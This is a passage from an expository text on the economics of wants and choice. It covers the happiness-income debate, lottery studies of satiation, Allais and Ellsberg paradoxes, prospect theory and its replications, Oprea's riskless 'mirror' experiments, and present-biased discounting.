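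Oparina and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Gallup data for 2009 to 2019. They found that economic growth was associated with rising happiness in low- and middle-income countries, but not in high-income ones. They compared each country with itself from year to year, adjusting for unemployment to limit the effect of booms and recessions. O'Connor objects that yearly comparisons still pick up short-run changes, and Oparina and colleagues concede they would have liked a longer period.

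The result also depends on which countries the sample includes. Easterlin and O'Connor exclude 13 countries, most of them formerly communist, whose records cover only the recovery after a collapse. If those countries are included, faster growth goes with faster-rising happiness. O'Connor can reasonably say that a recovery differs from a long-run trend, but a critic can reply that some of the clearest evidence that income matters comes from the countries where income changed most.

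O'Connor also points out that, even on the largest estimate in the 2022 study, raising a country's growth rate by one percentage point would take about a century to add one point to its average happiness. That is still more than twice the gain predicted by comparisons between richer and poorer people. A century of such extra growth would make incomes about 2.7 times what they would otherwise have been, and at 0.4 points for each unit of log income, the curve for individuals would predict a gain of only 0.4 points. The paradox depends on the other estimates being smaller, and on how confidently researchers can use a few decades of surveys to rule out a modest effect.

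### Adaptation and comparison with others

One possible explanation for the paradox is adaptation, in which people get used to a higher income. Another is social comparison, in which they judge their income against other people's, an idea similar to Keynes's relative needs. In the simplest version of adaptation, happiness depends on a person's current income divided by her income a few years ago. In the simplest version of comparison, happiness depends on her income divided by the average income of the people around her. The two versions make different predictions.

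| Situation | Adaptation alone | Comparison alone |
|---|---|---|
| She has always earned twice as much as her neighbours | No happier than they are | Happier than they are |
| Her income doubles and her neighbours' incomes stay the same | A temporary gain | A lasting gain |
| Everyone's income doubles | A temporary gain | No gain |

Comparison with others can explain both halves of the paradox, because some people are always ahead but not everyone can move ahead at once. Adaptation can explain why a country does not stay happier after it grows richer, but not why people who have been rich for years are happier than people who have been poor for years.

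In *Income and Well-Being*, Yu and Chen (2016) looked for effects of income comparison on well-being among 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. If people care only about how they compare with others in their county, a rich county should be no happier on average than a poor one, because the happiness of people above the average would be offset by the unhappiness of those below it. Positive emotions fit this pattern. Negative emotions were weaker where incomes were higher, even after Yu and Chen accounted for people's relative position, so living in a richer county may still reduce distress.

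Easterlin combined adaptation and comparison in a theory of aspirations, meaning the standard of living people think they should have. He argued that rich and poor young adults begin with similar aspirations, so those who earn more are more satisfied. As people's incomes rise over their lives, their aspirations rise too, so higher earners stay happier than lower earners but neither group gets much happier.

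Easterlin (2003), in *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being*, adds that people adapt more completely to money than to changes in their health or family life. He cites a survey in which 675 people with disabilities were less satisfied with their lives than 1,064 people without, and those with severe disabilities were less satisfied than those with milder ones. The evidence on marriage is less clear. Easterlin found that married Americans stay happier, but a German study he discusses, which followed the same people over time, found that they adapted fully to marriage and had almost recovered from widowhood after eight years.

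Growth may also do harm that offsets its benefits. O'Connor lists pollution, congestion and declining trust among the possible harms, and cites research by Małgorzata Mikucka and colleagues in which happiness was more likely to rise with growth where inequality was not increasing and social ties were not weakening. On this account, people benefit from higher incomes but lose something else they value, rather than getting used to their gains or envying each other.

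### How much money an ideal life needs

Happiness surveys do not measure what people want. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they wanted in it. Participants answered by choosing one of eight prizes in an imaginary lottery: US$10,000, $100,000, $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that the chance of winning was the same for every prize, so that participants would not worry about the work or risk involved in getting rich.

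In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. Bain and Bongiorno took choosing the top prize as a sign of unlimited wants. The share of people who chose it ranged from 8 to 39 per cent. It was highest in Indonesia and below 20 per cent in the United Kingdom.

People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality and emphasise group life, although University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* describes China as an exception, where few people chose the top prize. A country's level of economic development made no difference. Bain concludes that wants are open to social influence, which fits Pettini's view that culture shapes them. But the countries differ in many other ways, and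 people in different cultures may interpret an "ideal life" differently.

The lottery comes closer than a happiness survey to testing whether people always want more money. If winners can freely dispose of money they don't want, $100 billion could not leave anyone worse off than $10 million. Many people still chose the smaller prize, but satiation is only one of several possible reasons.

The question was hypothetical, so nobody lost any money by giving a modest answer, and some participants may have wanted to seem modest. Others may have imagined drawbacks, such as fame or kidnappers, just as people suspicious of a very generous offer imagine a catch. The wording may also have led people to name the amount their ideal life requires, which may be less than the most they would accept. Someone who thinks $10 million would be enough might still take another $100.

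The prizes were also far apart. Someone whose ideal was $30 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million, and if she chose $10 million, she was asking for only a third of what she wanted. And a person earning $50,000 a year would need 200 years to earn $10 million. Most participants could therefore have a limit and still want more money at any income they were likely to have. Economists can usually ignore a limit that far out of reach, as with the villager who would be satiated at a thousand loaves.

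Wanting money for other people complicates the results in the opposite direction. Bain reports that those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values. If they meant what they said, some of them may have wanted little for themselves, and the 8 to 39 per cent may overstate how many people want unlimited money for themselves. They are still not satiated in the economist's sense, since they have a use for more money. But some of those who chose $10 million might have asked for more if the question had reminded them of what they could do for others.

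The study is good evidence that most people do not think of their ideal life as one with as much money as possible, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse extra money.

### Easterlin's list of ten goods

After the 2022 study appeared, economists pointed Bain and Bongiorno to Easterlin's work as evidence that wants are insatiable. Easterlin had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that showed people a list of ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home, nice clothes and travel. Participants said which they had and which they wanted for a good life. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Easterlin found that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose. On this account, new wants replaced satisfied ones, as Jevons and Marshall had supposed.

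Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants. They argue that Easterlin had used only selected parts of the data. Bain adds that some of Easterlin's analyses used education as a stand-in for income, although participants had reported their incomes. About a third of the participants had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

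The average gap can be two goods even if a third of people have no unfulfilled wants, as long as the others want three more on average. But a third having none contradicts the claim that everyone always wants something more from the list.

Bain says that journal editors and reviewers resisted the paper, though he gives only his side of the story. By his account, they argued that insatiability is so basic to economics that rejecting it requires very strong evidence. He replies that he has repeatedly asked for the evidence in its favour and received none. His reply is fair, because an assumption's importance to a theory does not make it more likely to be true.

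The reviewers also objected that ten goods cannot cover everything people want. Bain calls this a double standard, because journals had published Easterlin's work, which used the same list. He is right that a list too short to show satiation is also too short to show insatiability. But the objection still applies to his own result. Someone who has all ten goods has no unfulfilled wants by this measure, even if she wants something that isn't on the list, such as a boat. Richer people own more of the goods, so they are more likely to have nothing left on the list to want. The yes-or-no question about happiness has the same problem.

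To avoid relying on a list, Bain and Bongiorno also looked at questions about money in general. Only about half the participants said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and this share rose between the 1970s and 1990s. However, a person who doesn't want a lot of money may still want a little more.

The reanalysis is also weaker evidence against Easterlin's theory than it may seem. If rich and poor people begin adult life with similar aspirations, those with higher incomes should have fewer unfulfilled wants at any one time, which is what Bain and Bongiorno found. Easterlin claimed that people's wants grow as they become richer. To test this, researchers would have to follow people or generations over time, ideally letting participants add to the list of wants.

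Bain reports that one chief editor, an economics professor, rejected the paper on the grounds that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain finds this dishonest, since textbooks tell students that human wants are unlimited. Economists who use non-satiation as a modelling convenience can answer that charge, but their defence doesn't apply to textbooks that present it as a fact about people. Explaining scarcity doesn't require the stronger claim either, since Menger explained it without assuming that wants are unlimited.

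### Choosing money on false expectations

Easterlin used his findings on happiness to attack revealed preference. In his account, economists see a person choose a higher income, infer that it makes her better off, and conclude that "more is better". He treats utility and happiness as the same thing, so for him the conclusion is false if extra income brings no lasting happiness.

Economists who use utility only to represent how a person ranks options could accept all of Easterlin's evidence about happiness, but they could no longer treat a person's choice of a higher income as proof that it improved that person's life.

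Easterlin explains why people might keep making such a choice even if it disappoints them. In surveys from 14 countries that the psychologist Hadley Cantril published in 1965, people aged 18 to 29 expected to be 2.2 points higher on an eleven-step ladder of happiness within five years. In 36 American surveys between 1959 and 1985, people expected on average to become happier, but their actual happiness stayed level. Easterlin argues that people imagine having a future income with their present aspirations, and do not foresee that their aspirations will grow. As a result, he argues, they spend too much time earning money and too little on their families and health.

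The surveys do not show that money caused these false hopes, since people may also have been too optimistic about love or work. But if Easterlin is right, a woman could give up her evenings for every raise her employer offers without any raise making her happier for long. An observer who looked only at her choices would see someone who always prefers more money.

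## Choices under risk that break expected utility, 1953 to 2026

Someone who accepts every raise chooses consistently, even if the money disappoints her, but many people are less consistent when they choose between gambles. Since 1953, experimenters have collected pairs of choices that expected utility theory cannot explain, whether the utility function rises forever or peaks at a satiation point. Psychologists developed prospect theory to describe these choices. Economists still disagree about whether the choices reflect what people want or mistakes in judging what a gamble is worth.

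### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a problem with two choices. In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and then D.

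Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

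0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This contradicts the earlier result, so no utility function allows both choices.

The American statistician Leonard Savage explained the contradiction by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
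| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Under the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect either choice, like the biscuit in the café owner's coin flip. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A over B should choose C over D.

Savage had chosen A and D himself. After working through the tickets, he decided that D had been a mistake and switched to C. Allais thought the original pair was reasonable. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for both positions in 1974, many still rejected Savage's.

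A defender of A and D can appeal to regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, while someone who chooses D would probably have won nothing anyway. If getting nothing is worse in the first case, the two cases should have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. By Broome's rule, this defence works only if it is rational to care about the difference.

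### Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a related problem in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball comes out and one that pays $100 if a black ball comes out. Most people bet on red. She then chooses between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, and most people choose black or yellow.

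Suppose she assigns a probability to each colour. Her first choice implies P(red) > P(black). Her second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, whatever utility she gets from $100.

Both popular bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. It may come partly from trouble with complicated gambles. In 2007 Yoram Halevy found a strong association between ambiguity aversion and treating a two-stage gamble with known odds differently from the equivalent one-stage gamble.

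### Prospect theory

The Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than as levels of wealth. Since the reference point can depend on how someone describes the options, wording alone can change a choice. The value of a gain or loss x is

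v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these estimates, gaining $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. An α below 1 means each further dollar matters less, for both gains and losses. A λ above 1 means a person gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. AI researchers have since adapted this value function to train language models.

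People in the theory also replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, a 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.19 and a 90% chance gets 0.71, so people overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

One of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problems offers 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. Most people take the 3,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, most choose the 4,000. Under expected utility with u(0) = 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). The second requires 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Prospect theory allows both choices.

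| Option | Decision weight | Value of the prize | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

Cutting a probability from 100% to 80% reduces its weight by 39 per cent, but cutting it from 25% to 20%, also a reduction of a fifth, lowers its weight by only 10 per cent. Economists call the resulting switch towards the riskier option the common ratio effect. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, measured it in an experiment with 999 Americans and prizes of up to $30. Participants chose the safe option 74 per cent of the time when it paid for certain, and 15 percentage points less often when the experimenters cut both options' chances to a fifth of their original level. The effect was largest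 when the riskier option had a high chance of paying and almost disappeared when that chance was low.

The same weights can explain Allais's problem. In the 1992 version of the theory, a person applies w to her chance of getting at least a given prize. Choosing A over B raises her chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100%, which adds 0.088 to the weight. Choosing C over D raises that chance from 10% to 11%, which adds only 0.009. She will choose A and D if $5 million is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to her as $1 million. Under expected utility, no ratio fits both choices, because A requires a ratio below 1.1 and D requires one above it. But with α = 0.88, $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million, and she would choose B. To fit Allais's problem, prospect theory also needs a value function that flattens much more at very large sums.

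For ordinary sums, the 1992 estimates produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. The table compares each gamble's average result with the certain amount that, according to those estimates, a person would find equally good.

| Gamble | Average result | Equally good certain amount | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of gaining $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeks it |
| 90% chance of gaining $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | Avoids it |
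| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 | Avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 | Seeks it |

Overweighting the small chances of a prize and of a disaster could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

### Rabin's calibration result

Before prospect theory, economists usually explained a dislike of risk with diminishing marginal utility, as Bernoulli had. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation fails for small bets.

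Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. Let m(w) be the utility of one more dollar when she has w. If her marginal utility never rises, gaining $110 raises her utility by at least 110 × m(w + 110), and losing $100 lowers it by at most 100 × m(w − 100). Since she refuses the bet, 110 × m(w + 110) must be less than 100 × m(w − 100). The two wealth levels are $210 apart, so each time she gets $210 richer, the utility of one more dollar falls by more than one-eleventh.

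It follows that if she became $21,000 richer, a further dollar would be worth less than 1/13,000 of what it is worth to her now. If a dollar at her present wealth is worth 1 unit of utility, the first $210 she gains is worth at most 210 units, and each further $210 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so even an infinite gain is worth at most 2,310 units. Losing $210 lowers her utility by at least 210 units, losing the next $210 lowers it by at least 231, and losing $1,680 in total lowers it by at least 2,401. She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any sum, however large. Rabin used a sharper version of the argument to show the same for a loss of $1,000.

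Hardly anyone would be risk-averse enough to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 billion, but refusing small bets is common. In an experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, where no prize was above $30, participants chose the safe option 74 per cent of the time, while someone who cared only about the average payout would have chosen it half the time. An economist could reply that people who refuse a small bet might accept it if they were richer. But even if they would refuse it only over a limited range of wealth, expected utility still has implausible implications for how they would treat large bets.

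Loss aversion avoids the problem because a person judges each bet by its gains and losses from a reference point, not as part of her total wealth. Under the 1992 estimates, she accepts a 50–50 bet when the possible gain is more than about 2.7 times the possible loss. She therefore refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 but will risk $1,000 to gain $3,000.

### The endowment effect

Loss aversion also affects choices that involve no gamble. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported experiments in which they gave mugs to a randomly chosen half of a group of students and let the group trade. Owners and non-owners should have valued the mugs equally on average, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did, because owners typically asked for about twice as much as the others would pay. Loss aversion produces such a gap, known as the endowment effect, if owners see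 selling the mug as a loss and buyers see getting it as a gain.

The endowment effect makes it hard to describe a person's preferences with a single ranking. Suppose a student would pay at most $3 for a mug but would sell one she owned for no less than $6. She would rather keep $4 than buy a mug, but if she already owned the mug, she would rather keep it than sell it for $4. An observer who wants to know which she likes better must first decide whether she should start with the mug.

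The economist John List, who sold the baseball cards with poorer cards added, also tested for the endowment effect among traders in work published in 2003. He gave people one of two collectibles and offered to exchange it for the other. Inexperienced traders usually kept what they had, but experienced ones swapped much more often. Experience may have taught them to see goods as things to sell. People who part with things easily may also be more likely to become dealers, which could explain some of the difference.

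Misunderstanding may also contribute. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave participants practice and training before asking them to price mugs, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared.

### How well the findings have held

Because many famous results in psychology have failed to replicate, an international team in 2020 repeated 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. They asked 4,098 people in 19 countries and changed only the currency and the amounts of money. With all countries combined, 16 of the 17 questions gave the original result. Within individual countries, the team reproduced 247 of 304 effects (81 per cent). Of the effects, 77 per cent were smaller than in 1979. The success rate varied much more between questions (15 to 100 per cent) than between countries (69 to 94 per cent), so the remaining doubts concern particular questions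 more than particular cultures.

Researchers have also repeatedly found loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles. The average was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102. If value rises in proportion to money, a person with this λ needs a possible gain of almost $20 to accept an even chance of losing $10.

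Although people on average give losses more weight than gains, about a quarter of participants in laboratory samples do the opposite. Critics have also argued that at least half of the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's own 1992 test of loss aversion violated their theory.

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses matter more than gains only in some situations. They think much of the supposed evidence reflects inertia. A student who is indifferent between a mug and a pen may keep whichever she has because she has no reason to swap. Inertia could explain why List's inexperienced traders kept their collectibles, but it is a less natural explanation for someone who refuses a new gamble, since she is not giving up anything she already owns. The 607 estimates are good evidence that people in experiments usually act as though losses count about twice as much as gains, but they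 don't show why.

### Lotteries without the risk

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the American economist Ryan Oprea argued that people's choices show loss aversion and the fourfold pattern largely because gambles are hard to evaluate, not because they are risky.

Oprea's experiment used sets of 100 imaginary boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In a lottery, a participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In what Oprea called a mirror, she received the average contents of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 in this example. The lottery and its mirror looked the same and required similar thinking, but the mirror involved no risk. Anyone who understood the mirror and accepted less than $22.50 for it was losing money, regardless of her attitude to risk.

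In the main version, 184 people made a series of choices between each set of boxes and guaranteed sums of money. Their choices followed the fourfold pattern for both mirrors and lotteries, and deviations from the average payout were about 97 per cent as large for mirrors as for lotteries.

To measure loss aversion, Oprea filled half the boxes with a loss of $10 and half with a gain of $X, and found the smallest X at which a participant preferred the boxes to nothing. The mirror pays (X − 10)/2, so a participant should accept it whenever X is above 10. But people required a larger X, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. By this measure, 82 per cent of participants showed the classic patterns in mirrors, and only 14 per cent showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Participants who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to deviate more with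 lotteries (a correlation of 0.62).

Using four boxes instead of 100 changed little, so arithmetic alone does not seem to have been the difficulty. Oprea suspects that people use rough shortcuts to avoid the effort of thinking the problem through. He also found that asking people to name a price, instead of choosing from a list, changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. However, when he tested students with five times the usual incentives, the mirror patterns weakened to 82 per cent of the lottery patterns for the fourfold pattern and 54 per cent for loss aversion.

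Earlier experiments also suggest that complexity matters. According to Gu and Chan, expected utility fits people's choices well when the gambles have the same number of possible outcomes, and most violations occur when the numbers differ, as they do between Allais's A, which has one outcome, and his B, which has three. Gu and Chan also cite an experiment in which people's dislike of complex gambles weakened over successive rounds, which fits List's finding about experienced traders.

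### Did people understand the mirrors?

Oprea's conclusion depends on participants knowing that mirrors involved no risk. If they mistook mirrors for lotteries, they would price the two alike.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Ryan Oprea's data and found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 per cent, the typical participant priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts, but priced "mirrors", which pay a lottery's expected value for certain, at their exact value. Uri Simonsohn also reported on the research blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of all participants priced some gamble below a clearly worse one, such as a 90 per cent chance of $25 below a 10 per cent chance of $25. In earlier experiments the figure was about 3 per cent.

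Confused answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose eight people in ten correctly price the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, which pays $2.50 for certain, while the other two name random amounts between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The average price is $4.50, as if people had overweighted a small probability. For the mirror of a 90% chance, the median price would again be correct, but the average would be $20.50 instead of $22.50, as if people had underweighted a large probability.

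Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that participants made far fewer mistakes as they went through them. He also objected to using the median. Even among participants who made no mistakes, the average price of each mirror differed from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. Across all participants, about three-quarters of the pricing errors went in that direction.

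That asymmetry doesn't rule out confusion, because someone who picks a random price between $0 and $25 for something worth $2.50 will overprice it nine times out of ten. Oprea's better evidence is that errors with mirrors still predicted deviations with lotteries among people who had answered every question correctly. But 12.4 per cent of those people priced a better gamble below a worse one, so some may still have been confused or careless, and carelessness in both tasks would also produce a correlation.

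Experiments in which people choose between two options could help, because random choices pull the results towards an even split rather than towards prospect theory. Their results so far conflict. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices were almost identical for mirrors and lotteries, while George Wu, who co-wrote the comment, found large differences.

Bernheim and colleagues used another design and checked participants' understanding of every task. In their riskless tasks, each coloured ticket paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. The common ratio effect and the preference for the safe option were strong in the risky tasks but much weaker in the riskless ones when participants understood that there was no risk. When the safe option in a risky task paid for certain, people who had correctly listed the odds and prizes chose it 75 per cent of the time,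 compared with 67 per cent for those who had made a mistake, so misreading the gamble did not explain the caution.

These results count against the stronger claim that the patterns have little to do with risk, but they don't show that people evaluate risky gambles correctly. Bernheim and colleagues found that many participants who understood a riskless task still chose the smaller payment, so people can know all the facts and still fail to pick what they would like best.

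### Whether the patterns are mistakes or tastes

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's findings support prospect theory even if his mirror results are right. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes than to levels, and expected similar patterns without risk. They did not defend departures from expected utility as rational, and wrote that these must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Oprea agrees that prospect theory describes behaviour. In his reply to the blog post, he denies proposing to replace it with complexity and adds that economists have long been unclear about what the theory describes.

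Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Wakker uses it for any ranking that a person's choices reveal, even an irrational one, while Oprea uses it only for the ranking that others should use when judging what is good for that person. Both could accept that people weight probabilities badly and still disagree about whether to call the resulting ranking a preference.

The difference matters to anyone who chooses on another person's behalf. Suppose a woman considers a 90% chance of $25 equal to $17 for certain, as in the 1992 estimates, and her utility is a power of money. An adviser who assumes expected utility infers that u(17) is 0.9 times u(25), which makes the power about 0.27, so extra money quickly loses its value for her. An adviser who thinks she mistakenly gives the 90% chance a weight of 0.71 infers that u(17) is only 0.71 times u(25), which makes the power 0.88.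 Both must then choose for her between $3,000 for certain and an even chance of $10,000. The first adviser takes the $3,000, because half the utility of $10,000 is only about 0.7 times the utility of $3,000. The second calculates this ratio as about 1.4 and takes the gamble.

Wakker favours corrections of the second kind, which he and others proposed in 2001 to infer what people really want from the choices they make. Oprea also thinks that advisers and governments should not treat probability weighting or loss aversion as part of people's interests. But if the woman genuinely values certainty, the second adviser has exposed her to a risk she would have paid to avoid.

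Bernheim and colleagues tested whether people's doubts could distinguish the two cases, reasoning that someone who lacks confidence in a choice may have chosen badly. By that test, the people who had chosen badly were those who did *not* show the usual patterns, the opposite of what the comparison with riskless tasks implied. When asked why they lacked confidence, many people said they worried only that the gamble might turn out badly, or that they liked the two options about equally.

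The effort of deciding could also hide a person's real preferences. Someone who dislikes risk might find it harder to work out how much a risk bothers her than to compare averages, so she might choose the higher average to save effort. Her choice would look perfectly rational to an economist, even though she would have chosen differently with more thought. Bernheim and colleagues point out that even then she may not have made a mistake, because the better choice may not have been worth the extra effort.

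Another approach is to explain the problem and let the person choose again. Savage changed his answer when he saw the tickets laid out, but many of Slovic and Tversky's participants rejected his reasoning. Their first answers alone could not have shown who would want to be corrected.

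## Choices people regret: delay, temptation and wanting without liking, 1955 to 2026

Savage changed his answer to Allais's problem because he found an argument against his first answer. People also change their choices just because time has passed, as when they choose fruit for next week but take chocolate a week later. An observer who sees both choices must decide which one reflects what the person prefers. Cravings raise a harder problem, because people can pursue things that give them little pleasure even at the time.

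### Why constant discounting keeps plans stable

Economists usually assume that a benefit is worth less to a person the longer she has to wait for it. In the standard model, which Samuelson proposed in 1937, each day of delay multiplies the benefit's value by the same factor δ, such as 0.999. A benefit worth u on arrival is therefore worth δᵗu when it is t days away.

Suppose a person can have $100 on day t or $110 on day t + 1. She values money in proportion to the amount and multiplies that value by δ for each day of delay. She prefers to wait if 110 × δᵗ⁺¹ > 100 × δᵗ. Dividing both sides by δᵗ leaves 110 × δ > 100, which doesn't depend on t. She therefore makes the same choice on day t as she would a year earlier, and carries out her plan. A very impatient person, whose δ is low, is just as consistent, because she plans to take the $100 and still prefers it when the day comes.

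In 1955 the American economist Robert Strotz showed that if people discount a benefit only by how far in the future it is, their plans are stable only when the discount rate is constant. Otherwise, they will sometimes abandon a plan even though they have learned nothing new.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie found such reversals in animals. In an experiment published in 1974, pigeons could have a little food at once or more food a few seconds later. They nearly always took the smaller amount, but some learned to peck a key beforehand that stopped the smaller offer from appearing. Ainslie argued that value falls along a hyperbola, so that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD). If k is 0.25, $110 tomorrow is worth $88 today, so a person takes $100 today instead. If the $100 is more than six days away and the $110 still comes a day later, the same person prefers to wait for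 the $110.

Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, started from Ainslie's evidence. The Harvard economist replaced the hyperbola with a simpler formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used in 1968:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is the utility of what happens now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of later periods. A β below 1 gives every later period less weight relative to the present, which economists call present bias. The table assumes a β of 0.7 and a δ close enough to 1 to ignore.

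| When she chooses | Value of $100 on the earlier day | Value of $110 a day later | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead | 70 | 77 | $110 |
| On the earlier day | 100 | 77 | $100 |

When she chooses a year ahead, β shrinks both payments equally and so doesn't affect her choice. On the day, it shrinks only the $110, so she would need more than $143 tomorrow to give up $100 today.

In this version she changes her mind only when the money is immediately available, not six days earlier. Ainslie still prefers the original curve. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he argues that Laibson's formula doesn't easily explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it.

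### Foreseeing a change of mind

Strotz also asked what people could do about their future reversals. Suppose a form takes 10 units of effort on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 15 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday, the deadline. On Sunday, a woman with a β of 0.7 wants to do it on Monday. But on Monday the 10 units count in full, while Tuesday's 12 count as only 8.4, so she puts it off.

If she expects to be firmer the next day, which economists call being naive, she makes the same mistake on Tuesday and Wednesday and ends up spending 18 units on Thursday. A sophisticated woman with the same β knows that on Wednesday she would put the form off again, because Thursday's 18 units would count as 12.6. On Tuesday she therefore compares 12 units now with Thursday's discounted 12.6 and does the form at once. If she could bind herself on Sunday, she would do it on Monday and spend only 10.

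Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, suggested that people limit their own future choices by owning things that are hard to sell, such as houses and savings bonds. He compared such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs. In his model, an owner must start a sale one period before she gets the money, so she can't spend it on an impulse. When she decides whether to sell, both the spending and what she would give up lie in the future.

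### Snacks

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam without telling them it was an experiment. Each person chose an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar or a salty snack a week in advance, and chose again when the snacks arrived. The researchers visited either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit in advance | Of those, switched to an unhealthy snack |
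|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Just after lunch | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Just after lunch | 56% | 69% |
| Just after lunch | Just after lunch | 74% | 62% |

About half the participants chose fruit in advance, and roughly seven in ten of them later switched away from it. Only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit, so the switching was not simply random.

Hunger explains part of the pattern. Among people who would be hungry when their snack arrived, those who chose just after eating were twice as likely to pick fruit as those who chose while hungry. But people in the top and bottom rows were about equally hungry at both choices, and most of those who had first chosen fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they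 leave the self-control for later.

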